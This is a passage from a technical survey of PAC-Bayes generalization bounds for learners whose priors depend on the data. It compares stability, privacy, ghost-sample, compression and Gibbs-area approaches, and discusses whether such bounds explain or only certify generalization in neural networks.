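log-moment ≤ ½ · max over h of ln E_S e^(2F(h,S)) + ½ · ln E_S E_(h∼P̄) R².

Choosing F = (n/2)·kl makes the first term at most ½ ln(2√n), by the usual limit for a fixed hypothesis. The second involves the exponential of ‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖²/σ². The average of this exponential over samples is well controlled only if the center of the prior moves little compared with its width. Maurer assumes 12n·c_A² ≤ σ². Let V be the variance of the output, the average of ‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖² over samples. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, every Q satisfies

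kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ [2KL(Q‖P_S) + 6V/σ² + ln(2√n) + 2 ln(1/δ)] / n.

The constants 6 and 12 are three times larger than necessary. A lemma in the paper uses a Gaussian with twice the correct variance, which puts a factor of 3 in the exponent where the exact calculation gives 1. With this correction, the same proof gives 2V/σ² under the condition 4n·c_A² ≤ σ².

Maurer presents the variance V as an advantage over the 2018 bound, which always uses the worst case. V is at most n·c_A² and can be far smaller when different samples from D lead to similar weights. However, the condition on σ limits 6V/σ² to 1/2, so even V = 0 would lower the numerator by only 1/2 at most. The main drawbacks of Maurer's bound are the doubled KL and the minimum width. In the support vector machine example, √n·c_A is 0.2, so σ must be at least 0.69, or 0.4 with the corrected constants. Both exceed the width of 0.1 used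 earlier.

The 2018 argument has no such restriction, and a short extension lets it handle a data-dependent center too. For any Q,

√KL(Q‖P̄) ≤ √KL(Q‖P_S) + ‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖/(√2·σ).

If Q is a Gaussian of width σ, this is the triangle inequality for the three centers. For other posteriors, it follows from applying the change of measure to linear functions of the weights. The learner can compute the first term on the right, and r bounds the distance in the second. The ordinary kl bound then applies with P̄ as the prior. With σ = 0.1 and KL(Q‖P_S) = 500, the KL to P̄ is at most about 660, whereas doubling would give 1,000. For Gaussian priors, using a distribution-dependent prior as an intermediate step can therefore give a tighter bound than bounding the log-moment directly.

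### Stability compared with privacy

For a Gibbs prior, the two approaches make the same assumption. Requiring the log-density of P_S to change by at most 2c when one example changes is equivalent to requiring a single draw from P_S to be differentially private with ε = 2c. The term nc²/2 then equals nε²/8, the leading term in the 2026 bound on max-information.

However, the guarantees apply to different priors. Dziugaite and Roy's small penalty is for a prior built around one private draw, while Maurer's argument covers the whole Gibbs distribution, for which privacy supports only the penalty nε. With n = 10,000 and β = 1,000, nε is 2,000 and nc²/2 is 50, but Maurer's bound also adds c/2, or 5 percentage points, to the risk. For a Gaussian around one draw, the privacy penalty is about 77, with a slack of 0.025.

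When the prior is a Gaussian centered on the output of an ordinary training algorithm, privacy requires noise in the center, while stability allows a deterministic algorithm and uses its exact output. If the learner adds noise only at the end of training, both approaches need a limit on c_A, and they can add similar amounts to the PAC-Bayes bound. For n = 60,000, adding noise of standard deviation 100c_A to the center gave a max-information of about 17. Leaving the center exact and setting the prior's standard deviation σ to 100c_A limits ‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖²/(2σ²) to 16.7 at the same failure probability.

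| | Private center | Gibbs prior | Gaussian on a stable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | one example barely changes the probability of any center | one example barely changes the log-density at any hypothesis | one example barely moves the trained weights |
| Cost | max-information k added to the KL | c/2 added to the risk, nc²/2 to the KL | doubled KL and a minimum width (Maurer), or a KL to the expected weights (2018) |
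| Gradient descent on a network | yes, with clipping and noise | only if it samples the Gibbs distribution | only with a proven limit on c_A |

The last row determines which method is usable for deep learning today. In the hypothetical network with a million weights, training moved the weights by a distance of 10 and σ was 0.01. For the penalty in the 2018 bound to be at most 500 with 60,000 examples, replacing one image can move the whole weight vector by no more than about 0.0005. Maurer's published condition would lower that limit to about 0.00001. Clipping gradients limits one example's direct effect on a single step, but all later gradients depend on the altered weights, so the difference can grow. DP-SGD does not need to control that growth because its noise masks the difference at each step.

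In 2018, Rivasplata and colleagues left open the sensitivity of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Maurer suggests treating each step of Langevin dynamics as a small stable algorithm with added noise, which might give a guarantee along the whole training path, but doesn't carry this out. For Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, the only way Leroux and colleagues know to bound every point on a training path is a stability argument that has to assume Adam is stable.

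## Priors that see a doubled sample

Another way to restore independence is to mix the training examples with others and choose the prior without knowing which are which. We start with 2n independent examples from D, arranged in n pairs. For each pair, a fair coin flip assigns one member to the training sample S and the other to a second sample S′, called the ghost sample. The prior P may depend on all 2n examples but not on the coin flips, so swapping the two members of any pair must leave P unchanged.

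### Averaging over the coins

Let L̂′(h) be the average loss of h on the ghost sample, and take F = λ(L̂′(h) − L̂(h)) for a λ chosen in advance. Once the 2n examples are given, P is a fixed distribution and only the coins are random. For a fixed hypothesis h, let d_i be the difference between its losses on the two members of pair i. The coin decides only the sign of this difference:

L̂′(h) − L̂(h) = (±d₁ ± d₂ ± … ± d_n)/n.

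For a fair coin, Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of e^x and e^(−x) is at most e^(x²/2). Here x is λd_i/n, whose size is at most λ/n when losses lie between 0 and 1. The coins are independent, so multiplying the n factors gives

E_coins e^F ≤ e^(λ²/2n).

This limit is the same for every h and every set of pairs, so it survives averaging over P and then over the pairs. The log-moment is therefore at most λ²/(2n), four times the limit for a prior fixed in advance. By the change of measure and Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1−δ every Q satisfies

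L̂′(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ λ/(2n) + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/λ.

Banerjee and Montúfar (2021) state the bound in this form in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*. They also point out that an earlier version was wrong because it let the learner optimize λ after seeing the data without correcting for that choice. Choosing λ from a list requires a union bound.

The left-hand side still contains the ghost error instead of the risk. To replace it, average over S′ inside the exponential before applying Markov's inequality, which Jensen's inequality allows. If Q depends only on S, its ghost error averages to L(Q), and

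L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/(2n) + [E_S′ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/λ.

### Recognizing the training examples

Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced ghost samples in 1971 to prove bounds that hold for every classifier in a class. Jean-Yves Audibert brought them into PAC-Bayes in a 2004 doctoral thesis, calling priors of this kind "almost exchangeable", and Catoni used them in 2007.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, arrived at the same construction from information theory. They started from the bound on the average gap in terms of I(W;S). I(W;S) is infinite for a learner that reveals even one real-valued training example, although revealing one example hardly affects generalization. They replaced it with the conditional mutual information (CMI), which measures how much the learned hypothesis W reveals about the coins to someone who already has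 all 2n examples. That person only has to recognize the training examples, not reconstruct them. Each of the n coins carries one bit, or ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so the CMI is at most n ln 2, and a learner that reveals k examples and nothing else has a CMI of k ln 2.

Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, connected the two lines of work. Given the pairs, the prior with the smallest expected KL is the average posterior over all outcomes of the coins. This prior does not depend on the actual coins, so it is almost exchangeable. Its expected KL is exactly the CMI, just as the expected KL of the oracle prior P* is I(W;S). With the best λ, the average gap is at most √(2·CMI/n).

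The PAC-Bayes form adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. CMI is an average, so it can't rule out rare failures. For example, a learner that returns a fixed hypothesis 99% of the time and memorizes its sample the other 1% has a CMI of roughly n/100. The PAC-Bayes bound instead uses the KL of the posterior the learner actually produced.

These priors also keep the KL finite for deterministic predictors, for which a smooth fixed prior makes it infinite. The n coins can produce only 2^n training samples, so a deterministic learner has at most 2^n possible outputs, and a prior that averages its output over the coins gives a KL of at most n ln 2. A learner that memorizes coin-flip labels reaches this maximum, because knowing all 2n labels doesn't help predict which n of them it will store.

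### Thresholds on a line

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold classifier on a line outputs 1 for inputs at or above a threshold t and 0 for inputs below it. The class of threshold classifiers has VC dimension 1 because it can give a single point either label, but it can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0.

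Suppose a threshold t* classifies every input correctly, and the learner returns the smallest training input with label 1, or infinity if there is none. If the inputs are continuous, I(W;S) is infinite, so even the oracle prior gives no useful bound. Grünwald and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Roi Livni and Shay Moran showing that changing the learner doesn't solve the problem. For any learner of thresholds, some distribution with a perfect threshold makes the KL arbitrarily large or leaves the risk above 1/4, even if the prior may depend on D.

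With a doubled sample, the learner's output must be one of the 2n inputs or infinity. A uniform prior over these 2n+1 values gives a KL divergence of ln(2n+1), which is 9.9 for n = 10,000. At 95% confidence, the general bound then limits the gap to 5.1 percentage points.

Since this learner makes no training errors, a different F does much better. Let e^F be 2^k if h makes k ghost errors and no training errors, and zero if it makes any training error. A hypothesis that errs on one member of each of k pairs avoids all training errors with probability 2^(−k), so the average of e^F is at most 1. This gives

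L(Q) ≤ [E_S′ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / (n ln 2),

or 0.19% in the example. For the memorizing learner, the KL of n ln 2 makes the same bound vacuous, as it should.

A prior that favors the likely outputs is better still. Among the 2n inputs, the smallest with label 1 has a 50% chance of being in the training sample. If it isn't, the next one usually has a 50% chance, and so on. Giving the jth smallest a prior weight of 2^(−j) brings the average KL below 2 ln 2 for every n. The average risk is then at most 2/n, or 0.02%. The actual average risk is at most 1/(n+1), so the bound is within about a factor of two of the worst case.

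For a class of VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of ways to label 2n points to roughly (2n)^d. Grünwald and colleagues use this to obtain a KL divergence of at most d ln(2n), provided that the learner breaks ties consistently. This means that a learner that outputs h must still output h after the data are relabeled to match h and more examples labeled by h are added. Each output then corresponds to one labeling of the 2n inputs. Steinke and Zakynthinou show why this condition is necessary with a threshold learner that encodes its entire data set in the low-order digits of its threshold t. The encoding barely changes the learner's predictions, but it brings the conditional mutual information (CMI) close to n ln 2.

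The limit is useless for large networks. With n = 60,000 and a VC dimension d of one million, d ln(2n) is about 11.7 million, while even n ln 2, about 41,600, would make the bound vacuous.

### The missing half of the data

The ghost sample is "entirely hypothetical", as Steinke and Zakynthinou put it, so a learner usually can't compute P or the KL. If n extra labeled examples were available, the learner could measure the ghost error as an ordinary test error. Dziugaite and colleagues used real extra data, but to estimate an oracle prior. To get a numerical bound from the training sample alone, the learner needs a limit on the KL that holds for every possible ghost sample, like the one for thresholds.

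Grünwald and colleagues give another such limit, for a prior computed from k examples that the learner selects after seeing the whole sample. Averaging this prior over all sets of k examples out of the 2n makes it almost exchangeable and adds at most k ln(2n) to the KL. For k = 50 and n = 60,000, the log of the exact number of sets is 436. If the selected prior had a KL of 500, the gap would be at most 17.7 percentage points. Testing the prior on the other 59,950 examples, with a union bound over the possible selections, is simpler and lowers that limit to 8.7 points, so the doubled sample isn't worth using here.

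Their main theorem improves the rate by removing the square root from the KL term. It assumes a Bernstein condition, which roughly requires that hypotheses with nearly the lowest risk have nearly the same losses as the best one. For thresholds with randomly flipped labels, the part of the bound that depends on the KL shrinks like (ln n)/n, even though the training error stays above zero. The constants are too large for certificates, since at 95% confidence one term that doesn't involve the KL exceeds 1 unless n is above about 270,000.

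### Uniform convergence over nearby posteriors

A different approach also uses a doubled sample. It bounds the largest generalization gap in a class of predictors that depends on the sample. In *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019) take the union of the classes that all subsamples of size n from a doubled sample would produce. They measure this union with a form of Rademacher complexity, which is how well, on average, the best member of a class can match random signs. Finer bounds apply if the classes are stable.

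We can apply this to PAC-Bayes by treating each posterior as a single randomized predictor and taking the class to be all Q with KL(Q‖P_S) ≤ μ. For a prior fixed in advance, the change of measure and the inequality for fair coins bound the complexity of this class by √(2μ/n). With a data-dependent prior, the class changes with the sample, and its complexity depends on how much P_S can change. Foster and colleagues leave this complexity to be calculated separately for each prior.

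Awasthi, Kale and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Learning Bounds for Sample-Dependent Priors*, carry it out for stable priors. Suppose that replacing one training example changes P_S(h) by a factor of at most e^ε for every h. With D = max(KL(Q‖P_S), 2), they prove that with probability at least 1−δ every Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + O(√(D/n + ε + ln(D/δ)/n)),

where O hides a constant factor.

The doubled-sample argument gives nearly the same result with explicit constants. Let R be the average of P_S over all outcomes of the coins. Any two outcomes differ in at most n examples, so P_S(h) is at most e^(nε) times R(h), and KL(Q‖R) ≤ KL(Q‖P_S) + nε. R is almost exchangeable, so the earlier inequality applies. With the best λ, the gap is at most

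√(2[KL(Q‖P_S) + nε + ln(1/δ)]/n).

The nε term makes the bound much looser. In the earlier example of a Gibbs prior with β = 1,000, n = 60,000 and a KL of 500, nε is 2,000 and this formula limits the gap to 28.9 points. The privacy argument without slack gives 14.4 points because it keeps the smaller Hoeffding limit for a fixed prior. Maurer's direct bound gave 7.4.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a sharper theorem in which ε² replaces ε under the square root. It requires every P_S to give every hypothesis a probability of at least η, which limits the class to at most 1/η hypotheses, and it adds terms that depend on the Rademacher complexity of the whole class.

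Another of their bounds limits the total absolute difference between the two priors instead of their probability ratios. This allows Gaussian priors centered on stable weights, which violate the ratio condition. Here ε denotes the limit on that difference, and the bound multiplies nε by the complexity of the entire class. In the earlier support vector machine example, with n = 10,000 and a prior of width 0.1, ε can be about 0.016, which makes nε about 160. The complexity would have to be well below 1/160 for the bound to be useful, but even for thresholds it is typically of order 1/√(2n), or about 1/140.

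*Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) applies PAC-Bayes to randomly chosen sets of hypotheses to derive Rademacher bounds for data-dependent classes, without the stability assumption that Foster and colleagues needed.

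## Whether these bounds explain generalization or only certify it

A bound can certify one trained predictor by giving a correct upper limit on its risk. It can also help explain why training worked by identifying what about the data or the algorithm kept the generalization gap small. A held-out test gives excellent certificates, but Dziugaite and colleagues call it useless for understanding generalization because it shows only that a classifier generalizes, not why. They argue that if favorable properties of the data distribution are the cause, those properties have to appear in the bound.

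### The objection to split-sample priors

The tight split-sample certificates arguably do not explain generalization at all. In those runs, the posterior stayed so close to the prior that the bound amounts to a held-out test of the prior. The theorem takes the prior as given, so it does not explain why training on the first half of the data produced weights that work on the second half.

The argument is sound when its starting observation holds, but whether it holds depends on the experiment. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues started the posterior at the prior and penalized its divergence from the prior. Dziugaite and colleagues instead centered their posterior on the weights that ordinary gradient descent reached with all the data, so nothing kept it near the prior. Their KL measures how far the rest of training moved the weights. If that distance is small, the weights contain little information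 about the examples not used for the prior, which helps explain why the generalization gap on those examples is small. The bound does not explain why training succeeds on the data used for the prior, so it explains more when the prior uses less of the data.

The amount of data needed to build a good prior is informative about training. When Dziugaite and colleagues plotted the final weights against those learned from only a fraction of the data, the correlation grew stronger as the fraction increased. They infer that most of the variability in gradient descent arises early in training. The fraction that gave the tightest bound was larger for smaller batches, which they attribute to the extra randomness of small-batch training. They also computed hypothetical bounds using the best possible prior variance for each weight, given the posterior. This tightened the bounds a great deal when the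 prior used no data but made little or no difference at the best fractions, so the advantage of a good prior comes mostly from where it is centered.

The certificates are also useful in practice, even if they don't explain generalization. They are valid bounds, and a learner can train a network by minimizing them. In experiments with this method, the error kept falling until the prior had used about 90% of the data, which leaves almost all of the learning to the prior. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the method as secondary to their main aim. They suggest that their other bounds could support an explanation based on stability under the actual data distribution, but they don't develop one.

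### What random labels rule out

Stability and privacy do offer a reason for generalization. *From Privacy to Generalization* informally states that a model generalizes if it extracts information from its training set without memorizing it. But the standard bounds measure this in a way that ignores whether there is anything to learn.

Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors showed in 2017 that ordinary image networks can reach perfect training accuracy on randomly labeled images, even though no predictor can beat guessing on new images labeled this way. A bound that depends only on β, n, δ and the training error must also hold for random labels, so it is useless wherever a model can fit them, however easy the real data are. The bound of Lever and co-authors has this problem at large β, and so do the β/n bounds for Gibbs distributions.

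The argument extends to any stability or privacy parameter defined as a worst case over all samples. If the parameter is small enough to give a useful bound, the algorithm can't fit random labels, so these bounds don't cover learners that can. The restriction also raises training error on real labels. Maurer estimates that with 10,000 MNIST images, holding the gap to one percentage point would require β of about 100, at which the training error is very large. The objection doesn't apply to stability measured on the actual distribution, because the same algorithm can be stable on digits and unstable on noise, but that stability has to be estimated from data.

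### Fixed priors that respond to the data

A bound with a fixed prior can pass the random-label test because its KL term depends on the posterior, which is learned from the data. Compression gives the simplest example. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) point out that any compression scheme is implicitly a statement about which models are plausible, since a good scheme gives the shortest codes to the most probable models. If the code is fixed before seeing the data, and a network whose code has b bits is given prior probability 2^(−b), then the KL for a single deterministic network is b ln 2.

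If a network compresses to 8,000 bits and misclassifies 2% of 60,000 training images, the KL is 5,545 and the kl bound limits its risk to about 14%. If the labels are replaced with coin flips, a network that reproduces all 60,000 of them almost certainly needs about 60,000 bits, even if the decoder has the images. This is because fewer than one in a thousand sequences of coin flips has a code more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. The KL is then at least about 41,600, and the limit on the risk is about 50% or more, which is consistent with the 50% risk that any classifier has on such labels.

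Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, found that networks trained on structured data compress much further than anyone had shown before. They conclude that compression alone can explain many of the ways networks generalize. Compression is a stronger candidate for an explanation than a held-out test because it is a property that distinguishes real labels from random ones. The split-sample prior is a weaker candidate because it passes the random-label test only by having 50% error on the held-out examples.

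Maurer's 2025 paper replaces code length with the share of the prior that fits the data. Let π be the fixed prior, and let φ(t) be the probability that a hypothesis drawn from π has a training error of at most t. The Gibbs distribution Q_β has density e^(−βL̂(h))/Z_β relative to π, where Z_β is the average of e^(−βL̂) under π. Hypotheses with a training error of at most L̂(h) + r contribute at least e^(−β(L̂(h)+r))·φ(L̂(h)+r) to this average. Taking logarithms gives, for every r,

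ln(Q_β(h)/π(h)) ≤ βr + ln(1/φ(L̂(h)+r)).

With probability at least 1−δ over the sample and a hypothesis h drawn from Q_β, the kl between L̂(h) and L(h) is at most 1/n times the sum of this quantity and ln(2√n/δ). Setting r = 1 makes φ equal to 1 and recovers the worst case, β/n. A smaller r can give a much tighter bound if many hypotheses fit the data well. As β goes to infinity, the bound stays finite as long as the hypotheses with the lowest training error have positive prior probability.

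All of that probability counts, including the part from hypotheses far from h. Maurer thinks this partly explains the common observation that networks in wide, flat minima generalize well, because wide minima contribute more probability. Rescaling the weights can make a wide minimum narrow without changing the network's predictions, which critics raise as an objection to that observation. The objection fails here because the prior has to be rescaled along with the weights, so the probability stays the same.

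For 10,000 MNIST images at β = 100,000 and a test error of about 1%, Maurer estimates that hypotheses with a training error below 0.1% need a prior probability of only about e^(−100), or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This requirement is modest compared with the chance that a random labeling matches 10,000 coin flips, which is 2^(−10,000), or about e^(−6,931), and it makes the bound plausible for real data. But nobody can measure a probability that small by drawing networks at random, and Maurer concedes that the bound seems incomputable.

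### The area under the training-error curve

Maurer, Erfan Mirzaei and Massimiliano Pontil found a way around this in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, published in 2026. They use an identity that has long been familiar in statistical mechanics. (Parts of it had also appeared in a 2023 paper on PAC-Bayes bounds, which they found only after submitting theirs.)

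Let E(γ) be the average training error of hypotheses drawn from Q_γ. Differentiating −ln Z_γ with respect to γ gives the average of L̂(h)e^(−γL̂(h)) under π, divided by Z_γ, and this is exactly E(γ). Since Z₀ = 1, integrating from 0 to β gives

−ln Z_β = ∫₀^β E(γ) dγ.

The log-density of Q_β at h is −βL̂(h) − ln Z_β. Averaging it over h drawn from Q_β gives

KL(Q_β‖π) = ∫₀^β [E(γ) − E(β)] dγ.

If we plot the average training error against the inverse temperature, the KL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final height. The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the training error under Q_γ.

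For a single hypothesis with zero training error, the log-density is the full area A under the curve. With probability at least 1−δ over the sample and the draw, such a hypothesis satisfies

L(h) ≤ 2(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The factor of 2 comes from a convenient formula for inverting kl. Exact inversion gives a bound less than half as large, 1 − e^(−B), where B = (A + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The coin-flip example shows how the bound separates easy data from impossible data. When the hypotheses are all labelings, E(γ) is 1/(1+e^(γ/n)), and the area under the curve approaches n ln 2 as β grows. The exact inversion gives a limit on the risk of just over 50%. A model that can reach zero training error and has an empirical dimension of 100 in Catoni's sense has a curve below 100/γ. If the curve also starts at 1/2, the area up to β = 100,000 is at most 722. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a hypothesis with no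 training errors has a risk of at most 7.0%. The β/n bound is useless here because β/n is 10.

Both models fit their training data almost perfectly at high β. They differ at low β, where the Gibbs distribution is noisy and only patterns that many hypotheses capture can lower the training error. A learner can estimate this part of the curve from ordinary draws at each temperature, whereas the estimates of Z in the 2018 experiments with private priors depended on rare draws from the prior that had very low loss.

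In practice, training only approaches the Gibbs distribution, so Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil also cover the path toward it. Suppose a random training process starts at the prior and would leave Q_β unchanged. Let λ be the share of the initial KL to Q_β that remains after some time. The KL from the current distribution to the prior is then at most

λβE(0) + (1−λ)∫₀^β E(γ) dγ.

At the start of training, λ is 1 and the limit is the worst case. The limit falls toward the area under the curve as training proceeds, whereas many earlier bounds for such processes grow with training time.

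### Experiments with true and random labels

The experiments used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the noisy form of gradient descent that Dziugaite and Roy used. The main runs had 8,000 training images in two classes, digits 0–4 against 5–9 for MNIST and animals against vehicles for CIFAR-10. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil trained at β = 0, 500 and 1,000, then doubled β until it reached 64,000. They estimated the area by multiplying each gap between neighboring values of β by the average loss at the lower value, then adding the products. Because the true curve never rises, this overestimates the area if the averages are accurate.

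On correctly labeled MNIST, the training error fell from 50% to 17% at β = 500 and to 10% at β = 1,000. It fell more slowly on CIFAR-10. With random labels, it reached about 10% or less on both data sets only at β = 64,000. The prediction that fast early progress indicates good generalization therefore held for trained networks.

Turning the areas into guarantees is harder because the noisy algorithm samples only approximately from the Gibbs distributions. The paper has a theorem that accounts for this error, but even under optimistic assumptions and with the smallest network, which has 392,500 weights, it would require steps of about 10⁻⁷. The experiments used steps of 0.005 and 0.01. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil therefore calibrate their bounds by running the same algorithm on the same images with random labels, for which the true error is 50%. They find the smallest factor r such that r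 times the estimated area gives a bound of at least 50% at every temperature, then multiply the area for the true labels by r.

The table gives the calibrated bounds for true labels, at 99% nominal confidence.

| Data and network | r | Bound at β = 1,000 | Bound at β = 64,000 | Test error at β = 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 17.7% | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 23.5% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
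| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.08 | 8.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 29.1% | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 36.4% | 28.1% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 16-layer convolutional | 0.18 | 23.3% | 20.3% | 9.0% |

All the bounds lie above the test errors, some by very little. At β = 1,000, the bounds also rank the three networks on each data set in the same order as their test errors, although three networks are few for such a comparison. A fully connected and a convolutional network trained on 8,000 images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, showed the same pattern, with r = 0.14 and 0.17. For random labels, the bound is at least 50% in every run, but this is not independent evidence, because r was chosen to ensure this.

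The calibrated numbers are estimates and carry no guarantee. The method assumes that the KL for true labels and the KL for random labels stand in the same ratio as their estimated areas, but the paper sketches an argument for this only in a simple case, linear regression at very large β. A valid theorem requires the actual KL for random labels to give a limit of at least 50%, and r is chosen to give the smallest value that does. Where that condition binds, the calibrated value can't exceed the actual KL and may be smaller. The paper rules this out by assuming that the PAC-Bayes theorem has no slack. The factor was stable over ten random seeds, at 0.75 ± 0.02 for the two-layer MNIST network and 0.84 ± 0.02 for CIFAR-10, but stability doesn't show that it is right. At r = 0.08, the calibration cuts the estimated area more than twelvefold, and a bound using the full area would be much looser.

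On all ten MNIST classes with the full data set, the fully connected network had a calibrated bound of 24.7% and a test error of 3.4%. The best comparable certificate from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues with a data-free prior was 31.6%, for a predictor with a test error of 9.2%. But their certificate is a proven guarantee, and their split-sample certificates were much tighter, so the area method is far behind as a way of certifying a network. Its contribution is to trace the difference between learnable and random labels to something researchers can plot.

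### Why one prior suits real data

Even a small area or a short code doesn't explain why a particular prior fits real images so well. Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that statistical learning theory can't explain this. Suppose an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and the learner has seen that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both f(x) = x and g(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fit these values, but at x = 0 f predicts 0 and g predicts 9. Each belongs to a class of 361 functions, so a bound based on the size of the class is the same for both. PAC-Bayes and stability bounds don't distinguish them either, because relabeling the hypotheses leaves the KL unchanged and the definition of stability favors no kind of hypothesis.

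Past success can't justify the choice of prior, because learning which priors work also requires a prior. Training the prior on part of the sample leaves the same problem, since the training procedure has its own biases.

Some researchers answer that both networks and real data favor simplicity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) takes this view and recommends combining a flexible set of hypotheses with a preference for those with short descriptions. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland don't dispute the evidence, but ask which description language defines simplicity and why anyone should prefer it. They propose weighting every program by its length, where programs can use all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data. Their predictor cannot be computed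 and is not guaranteed to be accurate. The theorem also holds only for logarithmic loss on predicted probabilities and fails for error rates, which are the usual subject of PAC-Bayes bounds.

This criticism concerns whether anyone could have known in advance that learning would succeed. A PAC-Bayes bound with a fixed prior doesn't require that knowledge, because it measures after training how well the prior suited the data. It can explain why a network's low training error carried over to new examples from the same distribution, but not why the architecture and the world were so well matched. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland cite one clue to that match. In 2024, Gon Buzaglo and co-authors proved that functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space. Random weights would then tend to produce simple functions even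 before training. It is still unknown whether this bias extends to short programs in general.
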